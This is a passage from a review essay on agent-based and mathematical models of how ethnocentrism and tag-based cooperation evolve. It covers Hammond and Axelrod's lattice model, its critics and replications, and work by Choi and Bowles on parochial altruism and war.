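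Axelrod and colleagues and Jansson seem to disagree about the accuracy of tags because they are measuring different things. Axelrod and colleagues call tags weak and potentially deceptive indicators of relatedness, and Jansson replies that an indicator that is right 89% of the time is fairly accurate. Jansson counts common ancestry, whereas the 0.328 figure measures how much more likely helpers are than non-helpers to have helping neighbours of their own colour. A tag can be a good guide to descent but a much poorer guide to behaviour, because an egoist born by mutation into a family of helpers is related to all of them and still helps none of them. Such egoists live among helpers too, so the 0.328 figure can be modest even where nearly everyone is family.

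A second reply is that colours matter when the cost of helping is higher. Jansson's runs keep the standard cost, at which the lattice alone is enough to sustain cooperation. When the cost doubles, most of the cooperation in the original model depends on agents being able to tell colours apart, and Kaznatcheev and Shultz's results suggest the same. Jansson's statement that the lattice is both necessary and sufficient for cooperation is therefore too general. Kin selection can still explain these results, because colours could sustain cooperation at the higher cost by directing help towards relatives.

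If the mechanism is kin recognition, it also faces a problem that biologists call Crozier's paradox. Carriers of common tags find matches more easily, so they receive more help and their tags become more common still, until only one tag is left and it no longer distinguishes anyone. On the lattice, mutation keeps producing new colours, which partly hides the problem.

Scott, Grafen and West (2022), in *Multiple social encounters can eliminate Crozier’s paradox and stabilise genetic kin recognition*, excluded tag mutation to see whether selection alone could preserve tag diversity. Grafen also co-wrote the 2004 paper. In their model, individuals that met a partner with a different tag could look for another. If they could search without limit and without losing fitness, diversity persisted wherever kin selection favoured discrimination. Individuals that share a rare tag are nearly always relatives,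 but those that share a common tag may not be, so egoists invade the common tags first and the rare ones gain. Diversity was stable under a narrower range of conditions when searching was harder or reduced fitness more. Agents on the lattice cannot search, so this solution doesn't transfer to them directly.

Parasites may be another source of tag diversity, if rare tags also protect their carriers from infection. Scott, Grafen and West (2023), in *Host–parasite coevolution and the stability of genetic kin recognition*, found that parasite pressure often doesn't maintain diversity in the tags involved in resistance, because individual tags repeatedly become very common. But it can preserve diversity at a separate, neutral gene, which relatives can then use to recognise each other.

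The third reply from defenders of the lattice is that many of the environments in which early humans evolved were much more viscous than modern societies, and that physical closeness still strongly influences whom people deal with. This makes local interaction a reasonable assumption for some of human history, but it is a weaker answer to Jansson's objection that the agents' neighbours are largely clones. A band of early humans would have contained cousins, in-laws and unrelated members, and they could tell one another apart by face.

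### Facts and definitions

Much of the argument is over matters that simulations have settled. Both sides find that cooperation collapses when offspring scatter, and both attribute the success of discrimination to the resemblance between neighbours of the same colour. Simulations also show how much colours add to cooperation, but the amount changes with the cost of helping, which is why Bausch can seem to contradict Kaznatcheev and Shultz. How closely real human neighbourhoods resembled the lattice is also a factual question, but one for anthropologists and geneticists to investigate.

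Another open factual question is whether the same bias can arise when behaviour does not pass from parent to child. *Intragenerational Cultural Evolution and Ethnocentrism* (Hales and Edmonds, 2018) studies cultural change within a single generation, where kin selection in Jansson's sense cannot operate. In *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (Zhang, Hadzibeganovic and Han, 2025), agents imitate each other's strategies, and universal cooperators displace ethnocentric agents under some conditions, but the model also uses a different game.

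The remaining disagreement is about how to define ethnocentrism, so running the model again could not settle it. Hammond and Axelrod define it by what an agent does, so their agents are ethnocentric whatever the reason for their success. Jansson reserves the term for a bias that extends beyond relatives and familiar partners to strangers, and by that definition the lattice model shows very little ethnocentrism.

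The broader usage has some merit, since people often treat language or appearance as a sign of common descent, but it is very broad. Axelrod and colleagues give cnidarians fixed in one place, such as corals and sea anemones, as a natural example of tags that indicate relatedness. If "ethnocentrism" covers them too, a model can explain ethnocentrism without explaining why people extend the same preference to millions of strangers.

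## Why universal cooperators lose to ethnocentric agents

Universal cooperators and ethnocentric agents both benefit from living among relatives on the lattice, and they behave the same way towards agents of their own colour. Yet universal cooperators end up as 13% of the population and ethnocentric agents as 76%, so the difference must come from the interactions between agents of different colours, which are about a fifth of the total.

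Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev (2009), in *Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?*, describe two ways ethnocentric agents could outcompete universal cooperators. On the direct hypothesis, ethnocentric agents exploit universal cooperators of other colours by accepting their help and giving none back, and so reproduce faster at the border between them. On the free-rider hypothesis, universal cooperators lose because they also help egoists in neighbouring regions, and only ethnocentric agents can hold those egoists back.

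The two hypotheses predict different outcomes for universal cooperators in a world without ethnocentric agents. Universal cooperators should thrive there if their problem is exploitation by ethnocentric agents, but do badly if their problem is egoists.

### The arithmetic of a border

A simple calculation from the model's rules illustrates how both effects could work. Suppose two regions meet along a straight line, a tidier border than any in the simulations, so that each agent on the border has three neighbours of its own kind and one from the other region. Every agent starts with a 12% potential to reproduce. Receiving help adds 3 percentage points, and giving it subtracts 1.

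An ethnocentric agent that borders a universal cooperator of another colour gains 2 percentage points from each of its three neighbours of its own colour and 3 from the universal cooperator, which raises its chance of reproducing to 21%. The universal cooperator gains the same 6 points from neighbours of its own colour but loses 1 by helping the ethnocentric agent, which leaves it with a 17% chance.

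| Agents facing each other | Standard cost | Doubled cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnocentric agent and universal cooperator of another colour | 21% and 17% | 18% and 13% |
| Universal cooperator and egoist | 17% and 15% | 13% and 15% |
| Ethnocentric agent and egoist of another colour | 18% and 12% | 15% and 12% |

At the standard cost, universal cooperators can hold a border against egoists without protection from other agents, though they lead by only 2 points, compared with 6 for an ethnocentric agent. They can't hold a border against ethnocentric agents. At double the cost, they also fall behind egoists, while ethnocentric agents stay ahead of egoists of other colours.

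This fits the simulated results at both costs. Without readable colours, every helper was in effect a universal cooperator. Cooperation held up at the standard cost, but at the doubled cost it fell to 14%, compared with 56% when colours were readable. So at the standard cost, colours mainly affect which kind of helper provides the cooperation.

More generally, a universal cooperator on a straight border does better than an egoist when 3(b − c) − c > b, so c must be less than half of b. This is close to the 47% at which helpers without tags lost their majority in Hammond and Axelrod's runs. The calculation is too crude to expect such a close match, but the same reasoning also works on a different lattice. If agents have eight neighbours, an agent on a straight border has five on its own side and three across it. The condition becomes 5b − 8c > 3b, so c must be less than a quarter of b.

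*Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (McAvity, Bristow and colleagues, 2011) used a lattice with eight neighbours per agent and no empty sites. Agents inherited a separate rule for each tag and never compared a partner's tag with their own, yet those in the surviving clusters helped only partners with their own tag. Cooperation was about 90% when the cost of helping was less than a quarter of the benefit, regardless of the number of tags. Above that ratio it fell, but less so with more tags.

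The calculation is limited because real borders are ragged, and more than a third of the sites in the standard model are empty even after the population has stopped growing. An agent next to an empty site has nobody there to help or exploit. These irregularities matter little for the first and last rows of the table, where an ethnocentric agent leads a universal cooperator by b + c and an egoist of another colour by 3(b − c). Both leads are positive whenever the benefit of help, b, exceeds its cost, c. But the contest between universal cooperators and egoists is close, and a slightly different border could reverse the result.

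The calculation also overestimates how well ethnocentric agents do. They should win every straight border with egoists of another colour, but in the simulations by McAvity and colleagues, cooperation fell to zero once the cost exceeded half the benefit, except with eight tags. Ethnocentric agents cannot keep out egoists of their own colour, which may be part of the reason.

### Removing strategies from the model

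In 2013 the same three researchers published a longer study in which they ran the standard model with every combination of the four strategies. The program replaced any immigrant that had an excluded strategy and ignored any mutation that would have produced one. The table gives the average final number of agents across ten runs for the most informative combinations.

| Strategies allowed | Ethnocentric agents | Universal cooperators | Egoists | Traitors |
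|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1,183 | 229 | 123 | 47 |
| All except ethnocentric agents | – | 1,368 | 115 | 150 |
| All except universal cooperators | 1,395 | – | 139 | 32 |
| Universal cooperators and egoists | – | 1,517 | 143 | – |
| Ethnocentric agents and egoists | 1,414 | – | 157 | – |
| Ethnocentric agents and universal cooperators | 1,369 | 257 | – | – |
| Each strategy alone | 1,615 | 1,707 | 659 | 966 |

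Universal cooperators beat egoists by 1,517 to 143, about as well as ethnocentric agents do. The run with only the two helping strategies is even more informative because it contains no free riders, so holding them back cannot give anyone an advantage. Ethnocentric agents still win by 1,369 to 257. That is 5.3 ethnocentric agents per universal cooperator, close to the 5.2 in the full model. This is strong evidence for the direct hypothesis at the standard cost.

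Like universal cooperators, traitors are vulnerable because they help ethnocentric agents of other colours, who do not help them in return. Removing ethnocentric agents raised the number of traitors from 47 to 150, and traitors overtook egoists.

Egoists do poorly even without competition from other strategies. A world of egoists alone supports only 659 agents, because an egoist's offspring settle around it and do not help it. Universal cooperators alone reach 1,707, more than ethnocentric agents do, because they help each other across group borders. Ethnocentric agents therefore replace a strategy that would fill more of the lattice by itself.

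*Evil green beards* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion from theory by combining tags with assortment produced by population structure. When assortment is low, cooperators can use tags to build up cooperation among themselves, in cycles that alternate with periods of defection. When assortment is high, helping everyone could evolve without tags, and adding tags mainly gives agents a way to withhold help from others. The lattice at the standard cost resembles the high-assortment case.

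The evidence is less clear when the cost of helping is high relative to the benefit. The 2013 study also lowered the benefit from 3 points to 2.5, 2 and 1.5 while keeping the cost at 1 point. It reports that universal cooperators continued to do well against egoists when ethnocentric agents were absent. Egoists did better at the lowest benefit but still did not dominate. This is hard to reconcile with Hammond and Axelrod's result that cooperation without tags collapsed at a cost of 2 and a benefit of 3, which is the same ratio as 1 to 1.5.

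The size of the payoffs may explain some of this. On a straight border, universal cooperators trail egoists by 2 points in Hammond and Axelrod's version but by only 1 point in the other, so selection against them is weaker in the other version. The comparison is difficult because the 2013 study describes these extra runs only in words. Hartshorn (2012) made a version of the program public in *Agent-Based Model for the Evolution of Ethnocentrism*, so others could run the missing case, which includes every combination of strategies at the doubled cost.

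Kaznatcheev and Shultz also revised the direct hypothesis. Cooperation declined in their runs without colours, where no ethnocentric agents could exploit anybody. They concluded that unconditional helpers normally decline in a crowded world, and that ethnocentric agents escape this decline by living partly off the help of universal cooperators. They call this the dual direct hypothesis.

The border calculation partly supports their emphasis. Of the 4 points that separate the two strategies at the standard cost, 3 come from the help the ethnocentric agent receives and only 1 from what the universal cooperator loses. But decline can't be normal for universal cooperators at every cost, because they easily beat egoists in the restricted runs. In Kaznatcheev and Shultz's own simulations, cooperation without colours did not decline when the benefit was four times the cost.

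### Before the lattice fills up

The 2013 study also recorded 50 worlds in every period, whereas Hammond and Axelrod had reported only the end of each run. On average, ethnocentric agents and universal cooperators competed closely for about 300 periods, after which ethnocentric agents pulled ahead and universal cooperators declined. The population stopped growing at about the same time, and the share of interactions between agents of different colours, which had been rising, levelled off at just under 20%.

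This timing fits the direct hypothesis and the free-rider hypothesis equally well, so it is not evidence for one over the other. Under the direct hypothesis, exploitation across borders cannot begin until regions meet. Under the free-rider hypothesis, egoists in one region cannot draw help from another until then either.

Individual worlds also varied widely around these averages. In 16 of the 50, universal cooperators clearly dominated early on. In one of these, they were significantly ahead of every other strategy from period 111 to 350, and ethnocentric agents did not take a significant lead until period 425. Ethnocentric agents dominated early in another 16 worlds, and neither strategy established a lasting early lead in the remaining 18. Ethnocentric agents finished well ahead in all 50 worlds.

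These counts depend on the cutoffs the researchers chose between categories. Shultz and colleagues mention a 2008 analysis that had no separate category for close contests and found that universal cooperators dominated early in about half of 50 worlds. The 2013 study found that the average gap between the strategies over the first 200 periods followed a bell-shaped distribution centred near zero, so the three types lie on one continuum. The significance tests are also lenient, because they treat the agents in a world as independent when many are clones.

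A bell-shaped distribution around zero suggests luck, and the researchers tested this by manipulating immigration. In one set of 20 worlds, all the immigrants in the first 20 periods were universal cooperators, and in another set they were all ethnocentric agents. Two more sets had the same biases in periods 101 to 120. The early bias strongly affected which strategy led during the first 200 periods, but the later bias had almost no effect. In all four sets, ethnocentric agents dominated by about period 300 and continued to do so.

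While colonies are scattered, nearly all interactions are between agents of the same strain, and both strategies treat their own colour in the same way, so whichever has more founders grows faster. Once the colonies touch, how each strategy treats other colours also matters, and a head start does not help for long. Because the researchers set the bias themselves, they can conclude that the founders determine the early lead but have little influence on the final result. The experiment does not show how ethnocentric agents win the later contest.

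### What correlations between the strategies can show

Shultz and colleagues first looked at that question using correlations. They averaged the number of agents with each strategy over 50 worlds, then correlated these averages across the roughly 700 periods after the lattice filled up. The correlation between the numbers of ethnocentric agents and universal cooperators was −0.992. Controlling for the number of egoists left it unchanged, and controlling for the number of traitors weakened it to −0.764. The researchers took this as evidence that ethnocentric agents displace universal cooperators directly.

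The 2013 study replaced the correlations with a mediation analysis, a set of regressions that splits one variable's effect on another into a direct part and an indirect part that passes through a third variable. It tested whether more ethnocentric agents led to fewer universal cooperators by changing the number of egoists. The analysis used the number of ethnocentric agents in one period, egoists one period later, and universal cooperators two periods later, so that effects could run in only one direction. The indirect part was essentially zero, with a test statistic of 0.11 when significance required 1.96.

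These figures are much weaker evidence than they look. Once the lattice fills up, the total population stays just under 1,600, and the two helping strategies make up almost 90% of it. If one grows, the other nearly always has to shrink, whatever the cause, so a correlation close to −1 would appear under either hypothesis.

The 700 periods are also not independent observations, because only about a tenth of the agents die in any period. Each count is almost the same as the one before it, so shifting the series by one or two periods changes little. Averaging over the 50 worlds also removes the differences between them, which might have been the most useful variation. For example, it hides whether universal cooperators declined faster in worlds that happened to have more egoists.

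The regression may also have found no indirect effect because the number of egoists barely changed after period 300. A variable that hardly moves cannot account for changes in another, so the regression could have missed the effect even if ethnocentric agents kept egoists at a constant low level and universal cooperators could not have done so. The only way to see what a strategy was preventing is to remove it, as the restricted runs do. Because of those runs, the case for the direct hypothesis at the standard cost would be just as strong without the regressions.

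### Charging agents for telling groups apart

In *The Cognitive Cost of Ethnocentrism*, Kaznatcheev (2010) also penalised ethnocentric agents and traitors, because only they need to recognise a partner's group. Each simulation lowered their basic potential to reproduce, otherwise 10%, by a fixed amount between 0 and 1 percentage point. Helping raised the recipient's potential by 2.5 percentage points and lowered the helper's by 1. The results are averages over 30 worlds.

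A charge of less than half the cost of one act of help was enough to make universal cooperators fitter than ethnocentric agents. There were about 200 universal cooperators at charges up to 0.35 points. The switch came between 0.4 and 0.45 points, and from 0.7 points there were about 1,000 universal cooperators. Kaznatcheev concludes that ethnocentrism is fragile in this respect, and that the ability to tell groups apart probably did not evolve together with cooperation. The ability would have had to carry a very small cost, or to exist already for other reasons.

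With these payoffs, an ethnocentric agent on a straight border leads a universal cooperator of another colour by 3.5 points, far more than any charge that Kaznatcheev tried. But only a few ethnocentric agents have this advantage, because those in the middle of a region have nobody to exploit. All of them bear the charge in every period, so even a small charge can cancel the advantage, which would explain the low threshold.

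The experiment also supports the direct hypothesis, because universal cooperators took over when ethnocentric agents declined. If universal cooperators could not withstand free riders, egoists should have taken over instead.

Cooperation, however, fell from 95.5% of choices to 91.5% as universal cooperators became dominant, even though they help everyone. Kaznatcheev attributes this to egoists, who were about five times as common at a charge of 0.7 points as at 0.2, and whose refusals outweighed the additional help between colours. On this account, ethnocentric agents outnumber universal cooperators because they exploit them directly, and a mostly ethnocentric population cooperates more because ethnocentric agents suppress free riders.

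The second half of that account conflicts with the restricted runs, in which egoists were no more common among universal cooperators than among ethnocentric agents. Different settings probably explain the conflict. In Kaznatcheev's version, a helper lost 40% as much reproductive potential as the recipient gained, compared with 33% in the other. The higher ratio brings universal cooperators closer to the point at which egoists beat them on a border. Egoists that receive no help in Kaznatcheev's version also have a 10% potential to reproduce, equal to their chance of dying, so their numbers cannot grow without help. Universal cooperators of other colours could sustain them, while ethnocentric agents of other colours would not help. In the standard model, egoists start from 12% and depend less on such help.

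Suppressing free riders therefore seems to matter more when helpers give up more of their own chance to reproduce, as the border calculation also suggests. Kaznatcheev proposes that ethnocentrism might even be essential to the levels of cooperation that multicellular organisms or human societies require. A difference of 4 points between two very cooperative populations is weak evidence for that. Even when most agents were universal cooperators, agents in these simulations helped more often than they do in Hammond and Axelrod's standard case.

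If universal cooperators lose out in interactions between groups, they should recover when helping other groups brings something in return. *Cooperative Intergroup Mating Can Overcome Ethnocentrism in Diverse Populations* (2015) describes simulations in which they do. Universal cooperators became dominant when helpers gave up little relative to what recipients gained and agents could mate cooperatively with members of other groups. They did not become dominant when agents did not mate, mated only within their own group, or mated regardless of cooperation. Mating across groups also changes how agents inherit their traits, so this tests the explanation less directly than removing a strategy would, but the comparison with mating inside groups again suggests that the success of universal cooperators depends on interactions between groups.

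## Whether the result survives other games, tag numbers and networks

Most of the results so far come from the donation game, with four colours on a square lattice. They do not depend on one program, since Wilensky and Rand's replication also produced an ethnocentric majority. Rand and Wilensky argue in an earlier paper on the same work, *Verification and Validation through Replication*, that replication is even more valuable for computer models than for physical experiments, partly because it helps show whether a program does what its description specifies.

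Lima, Hadzibeganovic and Stauffer (2009), in *Evolution of ethnocentrism on undirected and directed Barabási-Albert networks*, wrote another version of the model in Fortran, using a lattice of about a million sites, 400 times as many as the original. Ethnocentric agents made up 77% of the population, egoists 9%, universal cooperators 8% and traitors 5%. The ethnocentric share was almost the same as in the original, although universal cooperators did somewhat worse and traitors somewhat better.

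### Games in which refusing is not always best

In the donation game, an agent always does better by refusing to help. Kaznatcheev replaced this game on the lattice with other competitive two-player games in 2010 and found that the ethnocentric result held. The lattice may explain much of that robustness, because agents on it interact mostly with relatives. A rule of treating one's own colour well therefore benefits other carriers of the rule in any game where an agent gains from its partner's help. A stricter test would have unrelated agents play these games.

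Jansson published a mathematical model in 2015 and summarised it for a general audience in Atlas of Science's *What situations breed ingroup favouritism?* In the model, in-group bias among strangers did not evolve in the prisoner's dilemma, but it did evolve in coordination games, where each player wants to do the same as the other, and in anti-coordination games, where each wants to do the opposite.

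The bias was most common in the stag hunt, a coordination game in which cooperation brings the best result but is risky. Suppose cooperating earns 4 if the partner also cooperates and nothing otherwise, while playing safe always earns 3. Cooperating is then the better choice whenever the partner is more than 75% likely to cooperate. If 90% of an agent's own group cooperate but only half of outsiders do, the agent can expect 3.6 from cooperating with a member of its own group and 2 from cooperating with an outsider. It therefore does best by cooperating with its own group and playing safe with outsiders, even if the group's members are not related.

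In the stag hunt, a tag is useful because it helps an agent predict what its partner will do. That prediction doesn't help in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, where refusing gives a higher payoff whether the partner is a helper or an egoist. In the donation game, an egoist born into a group of helpers gains by exploiting them, and its descendants make the colour a less reliable sign of helping. In the stag hunt, an agent that plays safe in a cooperating group earns 3 instead of 4, so selection removes it, and the tag can stay informative even if it indicates nothing about descent.

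Jansson's examples include which side of the road to drive on and whether to talk to strangers on the bus. Such situations are probably more common in everyday life than sacrifice for a stranger, but the favouritism they explain is milder. Two people who avoid a conversation because neither knows the other's customs would both have preferred to talk, and neither has given up anything for their own group.

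In anti-coordination games, by contrast, groups come to specialise. If members of one group usually take the last piece of cake and members of another usually let them, both avoid a fight. Members of the same group can't divide the roles this way, so they sometimes have to give way to each other. Jansson concludes that, on average, people offer the cake to their own group more often than to outsiders.

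That average can hide a large difference between the groups. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck behind the same snow and either can clear it. Each driver gains 3 points if the snow is cleared. A lone digger loses 1 point for the work, while two diggers lose half a point each. Two diggers therefore earn 2.5 each, a lone digger earns 2 while the other driver earns 3, and both earn 0 if nobody digs. Within one large group that mixes at random, 80% of agents end up digging. Suppose there are two such groups of equal size, and in meetings between them one group always digs and the other never does. Half of all agents then dig in those meetings, so on average agents dig more often for their own group (80%) than for the other (50%). But the group that always digs for outsiders treats them better than its own members, and only the other group favours its own.

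Zhang and colleagues' 2025 model uses the snowdrift game on a landscape where some sites are permanently uninhabitable. They kept the number of these sites fixed and varied how tightly the sites clustered, the number of colours and the cost of cooperation. Universal cooperators dominated when there were many colours, the cost was low and the clustering of uninhabitable sites was low to intermediate, even when the starting population favoured other strategies.

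The game's payoffs may explain why more colours would hurt ethnocentric agents. Two ethnocentric agents of different colours both refuse to dig and earn nothing. A universal cooperator paired with an ethnocentric stranger still earns 2, whereas in the donation game it would lose 1. The ethnocentric agent earns 3 by exploiting the cooperator, but with many colours it more often meets another ethnocentric stranger and earns nothing. It is therefore hard to attribute the result to the empty sites alone. Imitation, which replaces inheritance in this model, may also matter.

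### Why two colours are a special case

On the original lattice, ethnocentric agents were least common with two colours. One reason may be that two colours give traitors their best chance.

Robert Laird pointed out in 2011 that help across colours can sometimes sustain traitors. With only two colours, "different from mine" identifies a single colour, just as "same as mine" does. A red traitor and a blue traitor help each other, and each refuses agents of its own colour, including egoists. Two traitor lines living together can therefore support each other much as a single ethnocentric line supports itself. With eight colours, a traitor helps agents of seven colours, and most of those agents will follow other rules.

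On a lattice, however, a traitor's child nearly always has its parent's colour and settles beside it, so a family of traitors soon consists of neighbours that refuse to help one another. Traitors can do well only where the two colours stay mixed, and local reproduction keeps separating the colours. Even with two colours, ethnocentric agents remained a clear majority in Hammond and Axelrod's model.

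### Hubs, one-way links and newcomers

Every site on a square lattice has the same number of neighbours, whereas in many human networks a few people have many contacts and most have few. Lima and colleagues ran the model on networks of this second kind, called scale-free networks, and kept the payoffs, mutation rate and death rate the same. They used networks with two-way links and networks with one-way links. In half of the simulations, offspring had two parents of different sexes, who could not be siblings, so that parents from different groups could have children together.

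| Population structure | Parents | Ethnocentric agents (%) | Egoists (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | One | 77.3 | 9.3 |
| Square lattice | Two | 77.3 | 9.0 |
| Scale-free, two-way links | One | 70.5 | 20.4 |
| Scale-free, two-way links | Two | 42.6 | 41.1 |
| Scale-free, one-way links | One | 25.6 | 24.4 |
| Scale-free, one-way links | Two | 25.5 | 24.6 |

With two-way links and one parent, ethnocentric agents stay well ahead, but the share of egoists doubles. This fits Jansson's finding that the ethnocentric advantage disappears in large neighbourhoods, because an agent at a hub has many more neighbours than close relatives. The published shares for this case add up to only about 92% of the population. Universal cooperators and traitors are both listed at 0.45%, so at least one of those figures is probably a misprint.

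Having two parents made no difference on the lattice, but on the network with two-way links it removed nearly all of the ethnocentric lead. Mixed families alone therefore do not weaken ethnocentrism in this model. Most of the gain went to egoists, and universal cooperators reached only 4.5%, so these runs give little support to the idea that mixing spreads general goodwill.

On the networks with one-way links, each strategy made up about a quarter of the population. Lima and colleagues take this as evidence that the spread of favouritism depends heavily on network structure. But random immigration alone would also produce equal shares, without any selection. If one-way links had merely exposed helpers to exploitation, egoists should have taken over, and they did not. More likely, selection hardly operated on these networks, in which case the results provide little evidence about which strategy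 suits them best.

Jeong, Hadzibeganovic and Yu (2021), in *Evolution of cooperation in multi-agent systems with time-varying tags*, kept the square lattice but changed what a tag means. Their agents copy the rules of more successful neighbours. An agent whose payoff falls below a minimum becomes more likely to die, and a newcomer with a random rule fills each vacant site. In the main version, newcomers carry a "new" tag, which changes to "approved" once they have lived there long enough.

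With the usual four strategies and fixed tags, cooperation abruptly gave way to general refusal to help once the cost of helping passed a critical value. With changing tags, ethnocentric agents dominated only if the cost of helping was low and approval came quickly. On the original lattice, ethnocentric agents remained a majority even at double the usual cost. This difference fits the kin-selection account, because a tag that records how long an agent has been present gives no information about its ancestry, and the agents that fill vacant sites are unrelated to their neighbours.

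Jeong and colleagues also added an "altrocentric" strategy, which helps every approved agent and refuses every new one. It beat ethnocentrism and sustained cooperation at much higher costs of helping, especially when approval took a moderate time. Once approved, altrocentric and ethnocentric agents behave identically, helping approved agents and refusing new ones. They differ only as newcomers, when ethnocentric agents help one another and altrocentric agents help established residents, who do not help them in return. Jeong and colleagues present the result as an argument for generosity towards naturalised citizens, but it shows that a population does better when newcomers cooperate with residents before being approved, not that residents do better by dropping discrimination.

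### Populations without neighbourhoods

Some theorists have removed geography from their models and solved them with algebra. In a well-mixed population, every agent is equally likely to meet every other, so nothing keeps relatives together. Jansson's simulations suggest that egoists should win in such a population. Egoists do not always win in the mathematical models, and the exceptions show what has to replace the lattice.

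*Chromodynamics of Cooperation in Finite Populations* (Traulsen and Nowak, 2007) allows only ethnocentric helpers and egoists, in K possible colours. Suppose everyone is a red helper. Eventually a red egoist appears, exploits the others, and its strategy takes over. Nobody then helps. When a blue helper later appears by chance, it has no blue partners, so it gains and loses nothing. If luck produces a few more, they help each other and spread, until a blue egoist appears and the cycle repeats. Because helping never lasts, Traulsen and Nowak ask under what conditions helpers are more common than egoists on average over a long time.

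The answer depends on two rates of mutation. Let u be the rate at which an agent changes its strategy but keeps its colour, and v the rate at which it changes both at once. A change of the u kind sets helpers against egoists of their own colour. To compare the two types, add up what each earns against its own type and against the other. The helper's total is (b − c) − c, or b − 2c, and the egoist's is b, so helpers are behind by 2c. A change of the v kind sets helpers against egoists of another colour, who get nothing from them. The totals are then b − c and 0, so helpers are ahead by b − c. Weighting each contest by how often it arises, helpers are more common on average when v(b − c) > 2uc, which gives

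b/c > 1 + 2u/v.

If an agent is equally likely to switch to any combination of colour and strategy, v is K − 1 times u, because there are K − 1 other colours. The condition becomes b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1). The benefit must be more than three times the cost with two colours, and more than 1.67 times the cost with four. With very many colours, almost any benefit above the cost is enough. More colours lower the required benefit because helpers have more colours to escape to.

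Changing colour and strategy together is plausible for people who learn, since someone disappointed with one group might try cooperating in another. It is much less plausible if the two are separate inherited traits, as they are on the lattice, because both would have to mutate in the same birth. One of Traulsen and Nowak's genetic models encodes colour and strategy in separate binary digits. With four colours and a mutation rate of 0.5% per digit, the benefit must be about 200 times the cost to meet the condition. Traulsen and Nowak conclude that tags cannot sustain cooperation in such a genetic model without spatial structure, unless the same gene affects both colour and strategy.

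*Evolution of cooperation by phenotypic similarity* (Antal, Ohtsuki and colleagues, 2008) avoids this requirement with a model that replaces colours with positions on an endless line. A child has its parent's position or one a step away, and it inherits its strategy separately. Helpers help only agents at their own position. In a large population where positions change often and strategies very rarely, helpers are more common than egoists if b/c exceeds 1 + 2/√3, or about 2.15. The threshold rises to 2.57 if, on average, one agent every two generations picks a new strategy at random.

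The in-groups in this model are tiny. If N is the population size and v is now the chance of a step in each direction, two random agents share a position with a probability of about 1/√(8Nv). In a population of 1,000 where half of all children move one way or the other, this probability is about 2%. Two agents that share a position are likely to have a recent common ancestor, so position again indicates kinship, even though agents have no neighbourhoods.

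Neither model includes universal cooperators, which are the main rivals of ethnocentric agents on the lattice. *Evolution of in-group favoritism* (Fu, Tarnita and colleagues, 2012) includes them. Each agent has one probability of helping its own group and another of helping outsiders, which allows all four strategies and intermediate ones. Agents copy both the strategy and the group of successful agents, with a separate error rate for each.

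Errors in copying the group must be neither too rare nor too common, because everyone ends up in one group if they hardly ever occur, and membership doesn't predict how an agent behaves if they occur constantly. At the best error rate, according to the formula Fu and colleagues derive, full in-group favouritism is the most favoured strategy when b/c exceeds about 7.2 with two groups, 3.5 with four, 2.1 with ten and 1.24 with a hundred. Four groups would therefore not be enough at the lattice's standard ratio of 3. A weaker bias can evolve below these thresholds, in which agents seldom help but do so more often for their own group than for others.

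These results hold only for weak selection, meaning that payoffs barely affect who reproduces or whom others copy. Theorists can then calculate how often agents share a group and a strategy as if there were no selection, and add its small effect afterwards. On the lattice, help from neighbours changes an agent's chance of reproducing far too much for that approximation. The strength of selection can affect the outcome, as it did in simulations by Fu and colleagues, where in-group favouritism rose as selection grew stronger but fell beyond a certain point.

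The lattice model does not need many tags or special mutation rates because agents are born beside their parents, which keeps colour and strategy together. A well-mixed population has to maintain that link through mutation and copying, while egoists keep breaking it. The algebraic models also set a lower standard of success, since helpers need only be slightly more common than egoists on average, or selection need only slightly favour one strategy over the others. On the lattice, ethnocentric agents make up three quarters of the population for as long as the simulation runs. The review *Evolutionary models of in-group favoritism* (2015) concludes that such favouritism does not easily arise on its own in theory. The conditions above support that conclusion for populations without neighbourhoods.

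| Assumption | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Program | Independent versions on a lattice | 75% and 77% ethnocentric |
| Game, on the lattice | Other competitive games | Ethnocentric result holds |
| Game, among strangers | Prisoner's dilemma | No in-group bias |
| Game, among strangers | Coordination or anti-coordination | In-group bias evolves, most often in stag hunts |
| Game, inheritance and space | Snowdrift game, imitation and permanently empty sites | Universal cooperators dominate with many colours, low costs and low to intermediate clustering |
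| Number of colours | Two or eight instead of four | 69% or 79% ethnocentric |
| Network | Scale-free with two-way links | 71% ethnocentric with one parent, 43% with two |
| Network | Scale-free with one-way links | About 25% for every strategy |
| Meaning of the tag | Length of residence instead of descent | Ethnocentric agents dominate only at low cost and with quick approval |
| No neighbourhoods | Colour and strategy can change together | Helpers outnumber egoists if b/c > (K + 1)/(K − 1) |
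| No neighbourhoods | Tags change in small steps, strategies rarely | Helpers outnumber egoists if b/c > 2.15 |
| No neighbourhoods | All strategies allowed, agents can change groups | Full favouritism needs b/c above about 3.5 with four groups |

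## The case that in-group altruism and war evolved together

Agents in the models so far can refuse to help outsiders but cannot attack them. Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, added war between groups. They argue that neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders would have survived on its own among early humans, but that the two could have evolved together by making war common. In their model, the frequency of war depends on which traits have spread, whereas earlier models of group conflict assumed that wars happen.

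### Two traits and four types

The population consists of 20 groups of 26 agents, all of one generation. If other generations were included, a group would have about 78 members, which Choi and Bowles compare to an alliance of three hunter-gatherer bands. Agents carry no tags. An agent's in-group is the group it lives in, and changes as soon as the agent moves.

Each agent in Choi and Bowles's model inherits two hypothetical genes. One makes it an altruist or a non-altruist, and the other makes it parochial or tolerant. An altruist gives up c = 0.01 to produce a benefit of b = 0.02, which all 26 members of its group share equally. Its own share is about 0.0008, so it loses about 0.0092 by contributing, however many others contribute. When two groups meet peacefully, a tolerant agent gains g = 0.001 for each tolerant member of the other group, and a parochial agent gains nothing.

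If A is the share of altruists in an agent's own group and T the share of tolerant agents in the other group, the payoffs are:

| | Parochial | Tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Altruist | bA − c | bA − c + 26gT |
| Non-altruist | bA | bA + 26gT |

The last term drops out when the meeting is hostile. If half of each group is altruistic and half is tolerant, a peaceful meeting leaves tolerant non-altruists with 0.023, tolerant altruists with 0.013, parochial non-altruists with 0.010 and parochial altruists with 0.

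Only parochial altruists fight. Parochial non-altruists are hostile to outsiders but will not risk their lives for the group, and tolerant altruists make sacrifices for the group but not in war.

### What happens in a generation

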